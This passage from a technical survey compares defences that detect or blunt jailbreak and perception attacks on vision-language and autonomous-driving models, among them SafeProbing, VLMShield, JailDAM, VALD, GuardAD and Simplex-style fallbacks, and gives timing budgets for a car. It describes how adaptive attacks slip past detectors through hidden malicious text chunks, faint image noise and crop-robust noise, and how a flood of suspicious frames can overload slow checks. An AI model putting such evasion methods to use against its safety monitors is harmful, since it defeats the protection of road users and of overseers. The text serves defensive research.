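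Wang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks by an attacker who knew the model, the steering vector and all the settings. Between 14 and 25 percent of these attacks succeeded on MiniGPT-4, still far fewer than without ASTRA. On Qwen2-VL, 58 to 69 percent succeeded, so most of the protection was gone.

ASTRA corrects the model without raising an alarm, but a car also needs to know when to stop trusting its driving model. A builder could add an alarm that goes off when the correction is large, as it should be when an input resembles the known attacks. The builder would also have to test how the correction affects the car's path, because Wang and colleagues measured only text answers. Subtracting a vector can weaken an attacker's influence, but it can't recover a pedestrian that the vision encoder missed. ASTRA also acts only on tokens the model generates, so it would need a different design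 for a VLA that generates none.

### Checking while the model writes

A check on the first pass can't take account of what the model writes later. SafeProbing, from *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), checks the answer several times while the model is generating it. At randomly chosen points, it appends the words "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished answer and measures how likely the model would be to continue with "illegal and unethical". If those words consist of $m$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the score is

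$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln P(w_i \mid \text{answer so far},\ \text{"Note that this is"},\ w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

SafeProbing stops the answer if $L$ falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent per token. The appended words never appear in the real answer.

The timing of the checks matters because the signal can disappear before the response ends. In one published example, a jailbroken chatbot explains identity theft. The score falls from 4.37 after the introduction to 0.07 in the middle of the instructions, then rises to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people, so a single check at the end would have missed the harmful content. In a test with three types of attack on Qwen2.5, checking only the finished answer kept 29 to 62 percent of the responses safe, while checking at 5 percent of the tokens kept 82 to 93 percent safe.

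Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 1,000 samples to sharpen the signal. With checks at 20 percent of the tokens, the system gave safe responses to 95 percent of attacks on Qwen2.5, averaged over seven attack types, compared with 31 percent without a defence. It refused 18 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest. The score also separated harmful from harmless answers on three vision-language models, though some attacks that put text in images scored well above 2.0 and would have passed.

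SafeProbing slows generation by 12 percent at its lightest setting, which runs checks at 5 percent of the tokens. This adds 0.64 s to an answer that normally takes about 5.3 s. Running checks at 20 percent of the tokens adds 2.58 s, a 48 percent slowdown. Alpamayo-R1 generates only 40 tokens of reasoning, so the lightest setting would mean two checks per decision. If those checks also slowed it by 12 percent, they would add 12 ms to the 99 ms it takes per decision.

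Checking during generation would suit a driving model whose reasoning starts normally and then goes wrong. The builder would have to replace "illegal and unethical" with something like "dangerous for people on the road" and test whether the model's probabilities respond to the new wording. But the check relies on the written reasoning, so, like ECSO's second look, it offers little protection if the model has missed a pedestrian.

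### How the methods compare

| Method | Signal | Data used to fit it | Access needed | Attacks unlike the training data | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEARSIDE | Top layer, last input token | 500 pairs per model | Read hidden states | Tested with new images and texts but the same type of attack | 0.14 s for the whole pass |
| Single-Pass Detection | Logits at five positions | 600 inputs for Llama 2, 990 for Vicuna | Read logits | Main tests used the training attack types | 0.23–0.36 s for the whole check |
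| HiddenDetect | Refusal words across layers | A few example prompts | Read hidden states and output matrix | 80% caught, 17% false alarms (LLaVA) | None published |
| Contrastive Scoring | Middle layer, last input token | 2,000 inputs | Read hidden states | 94–97% caught, 10–15% false alarms (LLaVA); gradual attacks missed | 26–36 ms on top of a 638 ms pass |
| ASTRA | One layer, during the answer | 16 attacked images, plus ordinary inputs for the average | Read and change hidden states | Success of text-in-image attacks cut from 61% to 40% (Qwen2-VL) | 0.01–0.6 ms per token |
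| SafeProbing | Probability of a warning phrase | About 1,000 samples | Read probabilities and fine-tune a copy | 95% safe responses over seven attack types (Qwen2.5) | 0.64 s per answer at the lightest setting |

Only HiddenDetect and Contrastive Scoring have been through the same test, so the detection scores can't be used to rank all six methods. Encouragingly, HiddenDetect had a detection score of 0.90 on LLaVA in the test by Hua and colleagues, close to the 0.92 its developers reported, whereas different groups have obtained very different results for JailGuard. However, the prompts that Jiang and colleagues used to choose the layers include one in the style of FigStep, so the FigStep attack wasn't entirely new to HiddenDetect.

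For a car, Contrastive Scoring looks like the best starting point. It gives a verdict before the model writes anything, has the strongest evidence of working on unfamiliar inputs, and can be updated with a handful of new examples. NEARSIDE is simpler and needs less computation, and both could use the same hidden states. Either would need new training data from the road, including attacked scenes and a wide range of unusual but harmless ones.

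### Why a one-pass check can take two seconds

Passes differ greatly in size, so the number of passes is a poor guide to how long a check takes. Hua and colleagues timed a single pass at 0.64 s, more than four times as long as a complete NEARSIDE check. They used LLaVA-1.6, which cuts an image into tiles and can turn it into as many as 2,880 tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 576. This probably explains much of the difference, since the arithmetic in a pass grows at least in proportion to the number of input tokens. If one image takes 0.64 s, three images take about 1.9 s, and a car may have six or more cameras. A larger model or a slower processor also makes a pass take longer.

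Researchers also differ in how they count passes. Single-Pass Detection reads 25 positions when only the top five logits are available, so the model has to generate 24 tokens first. At the 173 ms per token that Wang and colleagues measured on MiniGPT-4, generating them would take over 4 s. Reading 12 positions would take about 2 s.

Finally, the measured time may cover work that a car does anyway. A published figure can include loading and preparing the images and running the whole model:

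$$T_{\text{published}} = T_{\text{prepare}} + T_{\text{pass}} + T_{\text{read}}$$

If the check runs its own copy of the model, all three parts are extra. If it reads the driving model's own pass, only $T_{\text{read}}$ is extra, and it delays the car only if the verdict arrives after the path. With Alpamayo-R1, a check that needs 26 ms after the first pass would finish at 46 ms, well before the path is ready at 99 ms, provided that the check doesn't slow the model down by competing for the same processor.

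However, a check that reads internal signals has to wait for the model to compute them. If the driving model needs 2 s for its first pass, a check on the top layer gives its verdict after 2 s, and one on a middle layer after about 1 s.

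## Running a small separate detector beside the driving model

A separate detector receives the same input as the driving model and doesn't have to wait for the driving model's internal values. Most such detectors have an encoder, which turns the input into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding, and a small classifier, which turns the embedding into a verdict. The detector generates no text. It also works with a closed driving model, and the builder doesn't have to refit it every time the driving model changes.

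### How long a parallel check may take

In the example car, a parallel detector adds no delay if it finishes within the driving model's 60 ms. If the car needs the verdict only when it sends the command to the brakes and steering, the detector can take up to 85 ms, because it can also use the planner's 10 ms and the 15 ms set aside for the check. This assumes that the detector has its own processor and that no other check needs the last 15 ms.

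### VLMShield

VLMShield, which Qi and colleagues developed to block malicious prompts, builds on CLIP, an open model from OpenAI. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. VLMShield uses them in six steps:

1. It splits the text into chunks of up to 75 tokens, because CLIP accepts only 77 and needs two of those to mark the start and end. Neighbouring chunks overlap by ten tokens.
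2. The text encoder turns each chunk $i$ into an embedding $e_i$ of 768 numbers.
3. VLMShield gives each chunk a weight $w_i$, which is its average cosine similarity to the other chunks, and computes the weighted average of the embeddings.
4. The image encoder turns the image into another 768 numbers.
5. VLMShield joins the two lists into one of 1,536 numbers.
6. A three-layer network with about 2.1 million parameters turns these into the probability that the input is harmless.

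Suppose a text has three chunks. Chunks A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.4. The weights are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, so C, the chunk least like the others, contributes 28 percent of the average instead of 33 percent.

Qi and colleagues trained the network on about 80 percent of a set of 22,000 harmless and 22,400 malicious prompts and tested it on the rest. It missed 0.19 percent of the image-based attacks and none of the text-based ones. On five attack sets not used in training, it missed between 0 and 2.13 percent. It classified between 96.33 and 100 percent of harmless inputs correctly, depending on the test set.

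The 96.33 percent comes from MM-Vet, a set of only 218 questions, so it means eight false alarms. One was for a question about a step in a tyre repair diagram. Qi and colleagues think the detector reacted to language about handling tools, which also occurs in harmful instructions. A car's navigation and maintenance messages contain many instructions too, so a builder would need to include them in the training data.

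A lower threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. VLMShield normally passes an input if the probability that it is harmless exceeds 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, it flagged 0.66 percent of the MM-Vet questions and missed 5.27 percent of the attacks in one test set. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged none of the questions but missed 10.04 percent of those attacks. Having no false alarms in 218 questions is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.4 percent, which would be too high for a car.

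### Attacks designed to pass VLMShield

Qi and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on VLMShield. The attack program adjusted the text, the image or both to make the guarded model give a harmful answer and to make VLMShield classify the input as harmless. When the program optimized only for passing the detector, up to 6 percent of the inputs got through, but most of the altered inputs no longer produced a harmful answer.

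Another attack hid one malicious chunk among harmless ones. With 100 chunks in total, 8.73 percent of the attacks passed the detector. Qi and colleagues multiplied this by the share of inputs that still produced harmful answers, 43.8 percent, to get an effective success rate of 3.82 percent. This was the highest rate in their tests. The multiplication is only correct if the inputs that pass are as likely to produce harmful answers as the rest.

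A car can largely rule out the attack with many chunks by rejecting any command longer than 75 tokens. The other results are harder to apply, because an attacker who wants the driving model to overlook a pedestrian doesn't need a harmful answer, so the tests don't show whether getting past the detector would weaken that attack. VLMShield most often missed attacks that used images with very faint noise, which changed no colour value by more than about 2 steps out of 255.

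### Fitting 0.34 s into 100 ms

VLMShield takes 0.34 s per check, more than three times the example car's total time budget and four times the 85 ms available to a parallel detector. The car would miss every deadline if it waited for each result. Otherwise, it would act on two or three more images before VLMShield could flag the first as suspicious.

The design doesn't seem to require 0.34 s. CLIP's image encoder has about 300 million parameters and divides a picture into 257 tokens, so one image takes roughly 160 billion arithmetic operations. A processor that performs 50 trillion operations a second needs about 3 ms per image, or 19 ms for six cameras. The text encoder needs less. Much of the measured time is probably spent preparing the input, processing several text chunks and running the software. Removing the overlap between chunks cut the time to 0.30 s, and a larger image encoder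 raised it to 0.57 s. A version for short driving commands could be much faster, but confirming this would require building and timing one.

For passenger commands, even 0.34 s is acceptable, because the car can check each command before acting on it. But the danger of a command can change with the scene. For example, "speed up" is harmless on an empty road but dangerous in front of a school. To recheck a command, the car can store its text embedding and repeat only the image step and the classification for each new frame.

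A small encoder is less suited to checking what the driving model has recognized. The standard version of CLIP's image encoder takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. If the car shrinks a 1,920-pixel-wide camera image to 224 pixels wide, a pedestrian 22 m ahead is about 1.5 pixels wide. The detector may still detect that an image looks manipulated, but it can't reliably determine whether the driving model has missed a person.

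### Adapting chatbot data to cars, ships and robots

Detectors trained on chatbot attacks learn to recognize requests about topics such as bombs and fraud, but a dangerous driving command may contain only ordinary words. Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation*, tested such detectors on commands for a car, a ship and a four-legged robot on a building site. With text alone, the detectors were 56 percent accurate for the car, 73 percent for the ship and 57 percent for the robot. Half of the test inputs were unsafe, so guessing would score 50 percent. Adding the camera image lowered accuracy to 52 percent for the car and 53 percent for the ship.

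Collecting jailbreaks for every type of vehicle is expensive, so Marchiori and colleagues developed J-DAPT, which needs only harmless examples from the vehicle. It learns about attacks from general data and adapts that data in four steps:

1. CLIP turns the text and the images into embeddings. An attention layer combines them, so that the text representation can draw on the relevant parts of the images.
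2. A small classifier learns to distinguish general examples from vehicle examples, whether or not they are safe. The general examples that most resemble the vehicle data get more weight in the training.
3. A method called CORAL rescales the general embeddings so that their values vary, and vary together, in the same way as those from the vehicle.
4. A final classifier learns to separate safe from unsafe inputs on the rescaled, weighted general data.

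If $C_g$ is the covariance matrix of the general embeddings and $C_v$ that of the vehicle embeddings, CORAL replaces each general embedding $x$ with

$$x' = C_v^{1/2}\,C_g^{-1/2}\,x$$

For example, when each value is a single number instead of a long list, if the standard deviation is 2 for the general values and 0.5 for the vehicle values, a general value of 3 becomes 3 ÷ 2 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Marchiori and colleagues report that J-DAPT stopped an average of 98.85 percent of the attacks on the three machines. It took about 0.08 s per input on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. That just fits into the 85 ms, but the figure is rounded and comes from a card that draws far more power than an in-car computer. The fastest general-purpose language model with comparable accuracy took 9.9 times as long, about 0.8 s.

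These results need caution because they depend on the encoder. When Marchiori and colleagues replaced CLIP with another encoder, BLIP, accuracy for the car was 0 percent. They point out that reversing the labels would make it perfect, but the builder would need labelled jailbreaks to know that the labels were reversed, and J-DAPT is meant for builders who have none.

The comparison with language models also leaves the detector's false alarm rate unclear, because it probably counted only attacks. Some small models scored close to 0 percent, whereas a model that called every input safe would score 50 percent on a test split evenly between attacks and safe inputs. If only attacks counted, a detector that flagged every input would have scored 100 percent.

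The unsafe test commands may also have been easy to recognize. Language models wrote them, while the harmless questions for the car came from existing driving datasets, so J-DAPT could have learned to tell the two writing styles apart. The ship results are evidence against this explanation, because a language model wrote the harmless instructions there too. Testing J-DAPT on dangerous commands written by people would help show whether it relies on writing style.

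J-DAPT deals only with commands. Marchiori and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the scene or tamper with the sensors, so they didn't test J-DAPT against perception attacks.

### Comparing inputs with a memory of unsafe concepts

JailDAM needs no examples of attacks. Nian and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate roughly 40 short concepts for each category of harmful content, such as "data breaches" for privacy violations. CLIP turns these concepts into embeddings, which form the detector's memory. For each new input, JailDAM scores how closely the text and the image match each concept and converts these scores into shares that add up to 1.

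An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to reproduce these shares for harmless inputs only, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar patterns poorly. Suppose the memory has three concepts, and a harmless command has shares of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. If the autoencoder returns 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the average squared error is 0.00007. An unsafe command might have shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the autoencoder returns 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the error is 0.08, and JailDAM flags the command.

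JailDAM scored 0.955, on the scale where 0.5 is chance, in a test with 528 attacks and 218 harmless inputs. It took 15 minutes to train and checked inputs about 60 times as fast as the next-fastest method in the comparison. However, Hua and colleagues later found that it raised many more false alarms when the harmless inputs came from unfamiliar fields, as the previous section described.

The memory also changes during use. JailDAM takes the part of a new input that the closest existing concepts don't explain and stores it in place of the least-used concept. This raised the detection score by between 0.02 and 0.11, depending on the test set. (The paper's text says that a strong match triggers the update, but the caption of its overview diagram says a weak one does.)

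If each car's detector updated its memory on the road, the detectors would soon differ slightly, and engineers would learn less about the others by testing one. Someone might also feed a car many odd but harmless inputs to push useful concepts out of its memory. A carmaker could avoid both problems by collecting new inputs from its cars, testing an updated memory centrally and then sending the same version to every car. It would also have to replace the concepts, because lists based on content rules for chatbots don't cover dangers such as driving the wrong way along a motorway.

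### Running a slow check only on suspicious frames

A builder can put a fast check on every frame and run a slower, more accurate one only when the fast one raises suspicion. If the fast check takes $t_1$, the slow one takes $t_2$, and a share $q$ of frames needs both, then

$$T_{\text{average}} = t_1 + q\,t_2 \qquad\qquad T_{\text{worst}} = t_1 + t_2$$

Suppose the fast check takes 20 ms and the slow one 400 ms, and 2 percent of frames also need the slow one. The average is 28 ms, but a frame that needs both checks takes 420 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.8 m. At ten frames a second, this happens on average once every five seconds.

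The share of suspicious frames also depends on what is in front of the camera:

| Frames needing the slow check | Average time | Worst time | Slow-check work arriving per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28 ms | 420 ms | 0.08 s |
| 25% | 120 ms | 420 ms | 1.0 s |
| 100% | 420 ms | 420 ms | 4.0 s |

If more than 25 percent of frames are suspicious, one processor can't keep up and frames queue, so the delay grows beyond the 420 ms in the table. If every frame is suspicious for five seconds, 15 seconds of unfinished work remains at the end. An attacker may be able to cause this with a poster that triggers the fast check but would pass the slow one, and a low sun could have the same effect.

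The slow check should therefore have its own processor and always take the newest frame, dropping any that are still waiting. The builder could also run it continuously, whatever the fast check's result. At 400 ms per check, it would produce 2.5 results a second, and an attacker couldn't increase its workload. It would report a new attack up to 0.8 s after the attack began. In 0.8 s, a car at 50 km/h travels 11 m, which is too far if a pedestrian steps out but may be acceptable for a misleading sign first visible from 50 m.

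If the car raises an alarm only when both checks flag a frame, it catches fewer attacks than with the fast check alone but raises far fewer false alarms. If the fast check catches 95 percent of attacks and the slow one catches 90 percent of those, together they catch 85.5 percent. If they wrongly flag 2 percent and 5 percent of harmless frames and their errors are independent, both flag only 0.1 percent. The fast check should therefore be sensitive, because the slow one can correct its false alarms but never receives the attacks the fast one misses.

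### VALD and the value of extra views

Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, designed a staged defence against images that make a VLM describe something false. This is closer to a perception attack on a car than the jailbreaks in the other tests. It works as follows:

1. VALD makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking it slightly. The VLM's vision encoder processes them together with the original, and VALD compares the embeddings. If the copies are similar enough to the original on average, the image passes.
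2. If not, the VLM describes the original and all ten copies, which takes 11 queries. VALD compares the answers with JailGuard's method and accepts the original answer if they agree.
3. If they disagree, a larger language model combines the 11 descriptions into one, keeping the details that most of them share.

The fast first stage adds little delay. LLaVA takes 1.8 s to describe an image without the defence and 1.9 s with the first stage. An image that has to go through all three stages takes 22.9 s in total, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 318 m in that time.

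VALD sets the threshold so that about 5 percent of clean images fail the first stage. With LLaVA, the complete detector had a measured false-alarm rate of 4 percent. If 95 percent of the images are clean, about 8.8 percent go through the slow stages, so the formula gives an average time of 1.9 + 0.088 × 21 = 3.7 s. Kadvil and colleagues measured 3.8 s. When half of the images were attacks, the average rose to about 12.8 s, so an attacker can slow the system down even if the defence corrects every description.

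In these tests, VALD caught more than 99 percent of the attacks on LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2, and between 91 and 99 percent on Qwen3-VL. But the right threshold depends on the type of image. When Kadvil and colleagues moved to a second photo collection without resetting the threshold, VALD wrongly flagged more clean images. A car would need a threshold that works in rain, at night and in tunnels.

They also varied the number of altered copies. The scores below measure how closely LLaVA's final description matched one written by a person. Clean images score about 0.72. An attacker needs access to the vision encoder to compute the noise for MF-ii but not for M-Attack, which uses noise designed to survive cropping.

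| Altered copies | MF-ii | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.268 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.689 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.709 | 0.532 |
| 6 | 0.716 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.673 |
| 12 | 0.717 | 0.640 |

Two copies are almost enough against MF-ii, but M-Attack still does a lot of damage with four. Twelve copies did worse than ten against M-Attack. Kadvil and colleagues explain that the language model may keep an error if enough descriptions repeat it. In one case, the VLM reported three motorcycles instead of two for most of the altered copies, and the combined description also had three.

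Only the first stage is useful for a car, because the later stages are far too slow. Alpamayo-R1 has a published image-encoding time of 3.4 ms, so encoding ten more copies of the images would take about 34 ms if the time grew in proportion. A second instance of the encoder could process them while the driving model works. Without the later stages, the car would have to treat a failed first stage as an alarm and accept the false alarms. An attacker who knows the alterations could also search for noise that changes the embedding of every copy in the same way. M-Attack does this only for cropping, and VALD gave no protection against it when cropping was the only alteration used.

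### NutVLM

The cost of running NutVLM, the driving defence described earlier, depends on the kind of attack it detects. Its detector, NutNet++, measures how badly the reconstruction network reproduces each block of the picture. A patch causes large errors in one place, while noise over the whole image causes errors everywhere. Peng and colleagues combine two measurements into one score:

$$C = C_{\text{local}}\,(1 - H)^{0.8}$$

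Here $C_{\text{local}}$ is the share of the total error in the largest connected region of high error. $H$ measures how evenly the error is spread across the picture, from 0 if it is all in one block to 1 if it is uniform.

If a patch produces a $C_{\text{local}}$ of 0.7 and an $H$ of 0.6, the score is 0.34, far above the patch threshold of 0.02, so NutVLM covers the area with grey. Faint noise might produce values of 0.1 and 0.98, for a score of 0.004, which is below the patch threshold. If the overall error is still above its own threshold, NutVLM treats the input as having noise across the whole image.

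NutVLM covers a patch quickly, but its response to noise involves another check and a slower stage. CLIP compares the image with the text instruction, and if their cosine similarity is below 0.2, NutVLM computes the string that it adds to the instruction. This takes three rounds of optimisation, each running CLIP's image encoder on an altered copy of the image. An attacker who can push the similarity below 0.2 can trigger this work on every frame. Ordinary commands such as "turn left ahead" may trigger it too, because they don't describe what is in the picture.

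NutNet++ correctly classified 72 percent of driving images as clean, patch or noise, compared with 48 percent for the older detector it extends. Peng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the weakest attacks, which sometimes didn't harm the driving VLM. But with more than a quarter of images misclassified, the system will sometimes cover part of a clean image or leave a patch in place.

NutVLM's effect on the driving VLM varied by task. Under the strongest noise, it raised the score on weather questions from 35.4 to 38.5 and on time-of-day questions from 40.5 to 45.3. It lowered the score on traffic-light questions from 59.0 to 54.8 and on detailed scene descriptions from 36.4 to 29.0. The published overall scores show a gain of 0.9 points at this noise level, to 41.74. However, the undefended model's six task scores average 41.98, so the defence may have made the answers slightly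 worse overall.

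## Checking the planned manoeuvre and falling back safely

An output check tests the driving model's planned path against rules before the car follows it. If the path swerves towards oncoming traffic, the same rule rejects it whether pixel noise, a fake sign or a corrupted command caused the swerve.

The check can calculate the planned speed and braking from the path's waypoints. Comparing ten waypoints with 50 nearby objects takes 500 distance calculations. A processor completes these in well under a millisecond, so they fit easily into the 15 ms that the example car has for checking a finished path. But the check also needs information about the surroundings:

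| Rule | What the check needs to know | Sources other than the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | Position and speed of other road users | Lidar (a laser scanner), radar |
| Keep to a safe speed | Speed limit, how far ahead the road is clear | Map, lidar |
| Stay in a permitted lane | Lane edges, the car's own position | Map with satellite positioning |
| Respect right of way | Priority rules, traffic lights, approaching vehicles | Map and radar, but usually nothing for the colour of a light |

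Rules like these can't catch every bad decision. For example, if a fake sign sends the car down an open side street, the path breaks none of the rules.

### The minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Under its five principles, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, and it must take care where visibility is limited and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

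The rule against hitting anyone from behind leads to a minimum distance. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates until its response time is over, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The gap must be at least

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its greatest acceleration during that time. After the response time, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least $b_r$, and the front car is assumed to brake at a rate of at most $b_f$.

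RSS leaves these values to regulators, so the following ones are only plausible assumptions. Both cars travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The response time is 0.4 s, which covers the example car's wait for a frame, its decision and its brake delay. With $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_r$ = 6 m/s² and $b_f$ = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 5.56 + 0.16 + 17.98 − 12.06 = 11.6 m. It changes a lot with the assumptions:

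| Changed assumption | Minimum distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 14.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 20.6 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 23.7 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 23.9 m |

Once the gap is too small, the rear car must brake at $b_r$ or harder as soon as its response time ends, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. When the gap first becomes too small, the rear car still has just enough room to stop, so it either restores a safe gap or stops in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for travel along a lane.

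The proof holds only if its assumptions do. A car that crashes into a stationary lorry decelerates much faster than the assumed 8 m/s². Allowing for an instant stop would double the gap, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that normal traffic couldn't flow that way. RSS makes a similar compromise for hidden pedestrians by assuming that someone may be behind a parked bus but will not move faster than a set speed. A low assumed speed lets the car pass more quickly but doesn't protect a running child.

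A check can apply RSS to each nearby vehicle separately and use the strictest resulting limit on acceleration, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

### Handing control to a simpler system

Rejecting a path is useful only if something else can drive the car. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an architecture with three parts. A high-performance controller normally drives, without any guarantee of safety. A safe controller has the simpler job of keeping the vehicle out of danger. A monitor decides which of the two is in control. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of the earlier design.

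The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent a crash. Suppose the safe controller can only brake. At 50 km/h, the example car travels 2.8 m while its brakes respond and another 16.1 m while braking to a stop. It also travels 1.4 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch when an obstacle is about 20 m away.

Moving traffic makes a planned manoeuvre harder to check. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor predicts the area the car could reach with the proposed action. It switches to the fallback if that area overlaps with an obstacle or with the predicted area of another vehicle. The monitor assumes that the other vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time, so the prediction can be wrong if, for example, a cyclist swerves.

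In the original design, both the safe controller and the monitor have to be correct. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) drops this requirement for the controller but not for the monitor. The traditional safe controller keeps control permanently after a switch, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version can switch back, which a car also needs to do because a single false alarm would otherwise end the journey.

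*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because nobody can yet fully verify realistic systems that contain large neural networks. Carmakers are adopting similar arrangements. Nvidia claims that the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an end-to-end AI driving system with a parallel "classical safety stack". In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, it also claims to have independent safety checks for Alpamayo.

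### GuardAD: rules that look back over several steps

Some dangers become clear only over time, such as a cyclist who gets closer in each frame. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAD*, apply logical rules to a short history of the scene:

1. Neural networks find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the front camera image and estimate how they are moving.
2. GuardAD turns this into true-or-false statements, such as "a bicycle ahead is approaching" or "the light is red". Other statements describe the driving model's planned action.
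3. Rules turn the statements into constraints. An approaching bicycle, for example, means that the car must slow down or stop.
4. GuardAD combines the constraints from the last four steps into an updated set.
5. If the planned action breaks a constraint, GPT-4o puts the constraint into words, and the driving model answers again with this text added to its input.

In step 4, the probability of a candidate set of constraints $Z$ is

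$$P(Z) \propto \exp\left(\sum_k w_k f_k(Z)\right)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of rule $k$ and $f_k(Z)$ counts how often the rule holds for the recent steps and $Z$. Suppose there are only two candidates, "slow down" and "no restriction", and one rule with a weight of 1. If three sightings of an approaching cyclist support "slow down", its probability is $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or 95 percent. With one sighting it is 73 percent.

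Zhang and colleagues tested GuardAD on VRU-Accident, a collection of accident scenes. GPT-4o judged whether each answer from the driving model would lead to an accident:

| Driving model | Accidents without GuardAD | Accidents with GuardAD | Average time without | Average time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 64.1% | 35.6% | 1.36 s | 1.77 s |
| Dolphins | 89.3% | 32.5% | 2.75 s | 3.54 s |
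| EM-VLM4AD | 53.9% | 43.1% | not published | not published |

The measured gain depends on the judge. With a second language model, Qwen-3, as the judge, DriveLM's accident rate was 81.3 percent without GuardAD and 32.8 percent with it. In a closed-loop test with the CARLA simulator, GuardAD raised the share of routes DriveLM completed successfully from 8.5 to 12.3 percent. That is a relative gain of 46 percent, but the car still failed on 88 percent of routes.

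Zhang and colleagues also compared DriveLM with an experienced driver, who operated a real vehicle in a laboratory while a simulated pedestrian rushed into the lane. The driver collided in 7 of 20 trials. When given the recorded images, DriveLM failed to stop in time in 13 trials without GuardAD and in 8 with it. The five-trial difference could be due to chance, and DriveLM never controlled the vehicle.

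GuardAD queries the model again after every alarm, so it isn't a single-pass check. If DriveLM's second answer takes as long as its first, a decision that raises an alarm takes at least 2.7 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 38 m. The average for Dolphins may also understate the delay. GuardAD can change an outcome only by querying the model again, so it must have sent another query in at least 57 percent of the accident scenes. At 2.75 s per query, this would add about 1.6 s on average, twice the published increase. Perhaps the timing runs contained fewer alarms, or the second answers were shorter.

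Zhang and colleagues also tried two versions that don't need a second query. One makes the car stop or slow down after every violation. It reduced DriveLM's accident rate to 28.7 percent, lower than with the full system, but the car was so cautious that its task score fell from 42.4 to 38.2. The other removes the forbidden actions and takes the highest-scoring one left. Its accident rate was 40.3 percent and its task score 51.2, compared with 35.6 percent and 52.2 for the full system. This second version is more promising for a car with a 100 ms budget, if the driving model scores a list of actions and the networks in step 1 are fast enough.

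The rules worked best on the dangers they describe. GuardAD cut DriveLM's traffic-rule violations by 74 percent and accidents triggered by other people's sudden movements by 66 percent. Other unsafe decisions by the model fell by only 19 percent.

Under the ADvLM attack, DriveLM's accident rate was 81.1 percent without GuardAD and 50.6 percent with it. But the attack raised the rate almost as much with GuardAD (15 percentage points) as without it (17 points). One likely reason is that GuardAD relies on the same camera image as DriveLM. These figures need independent confirmation, because all 15 published rates under attack differ from the matching rates without an attack by a whole number of percentage points, which would be very unlikely for measured averages.

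### Checking the picture with other sensors

An output check can approve a path through a pedestrian the camera has missed. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines the investigation reports of four fatal crashes involving cars under automated control. In three, the system hadn't detected a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored the person's presence. These failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

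Jackson and colleagues point out that Simplex doesn't normally solve this problem, because the safe controller relies on the same unverified software to perceive the road. A monitor with its own simple perception can miss a motorcycle if it ignores anything that reflects less than 10 percent of the laser points, but it may brake for snowflakes if the threshold is lower. Software that reliably distinguishes motorcycles from snowflakes may be too complex to verify.

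In their own design, the driving system must show the monitor that its path is clear. It selects laser readings that show an unobstructed line to points further along the road, and the monitor checks whether they cover the path densely enough. The sensor signs each reading digitally, so faulty or malicious software can't invent one. The signatures don't protect against an attacker who deceives the sensor itself.

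*Perception Simplex* checks for obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm instead of a neural network. The algorithm separates the ground from anything that rises steeply above it and groups the remaining points into obstacles, without identifying them. The car brakes if it could hit an obstacle that the driving software hasn't detected. An end-to-end VLA may not produce a list of detected objects, so a builder would have to compare the obstacles with the VLA's planned path instead.

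Because the algorithm follows fixed geometric rules, Bansal and colleagues could calculate the distance $D$ from which it always detects an obstacle of a given height. This gives a maximum safe speed:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(bL)^2 + 2bD} - bL$$

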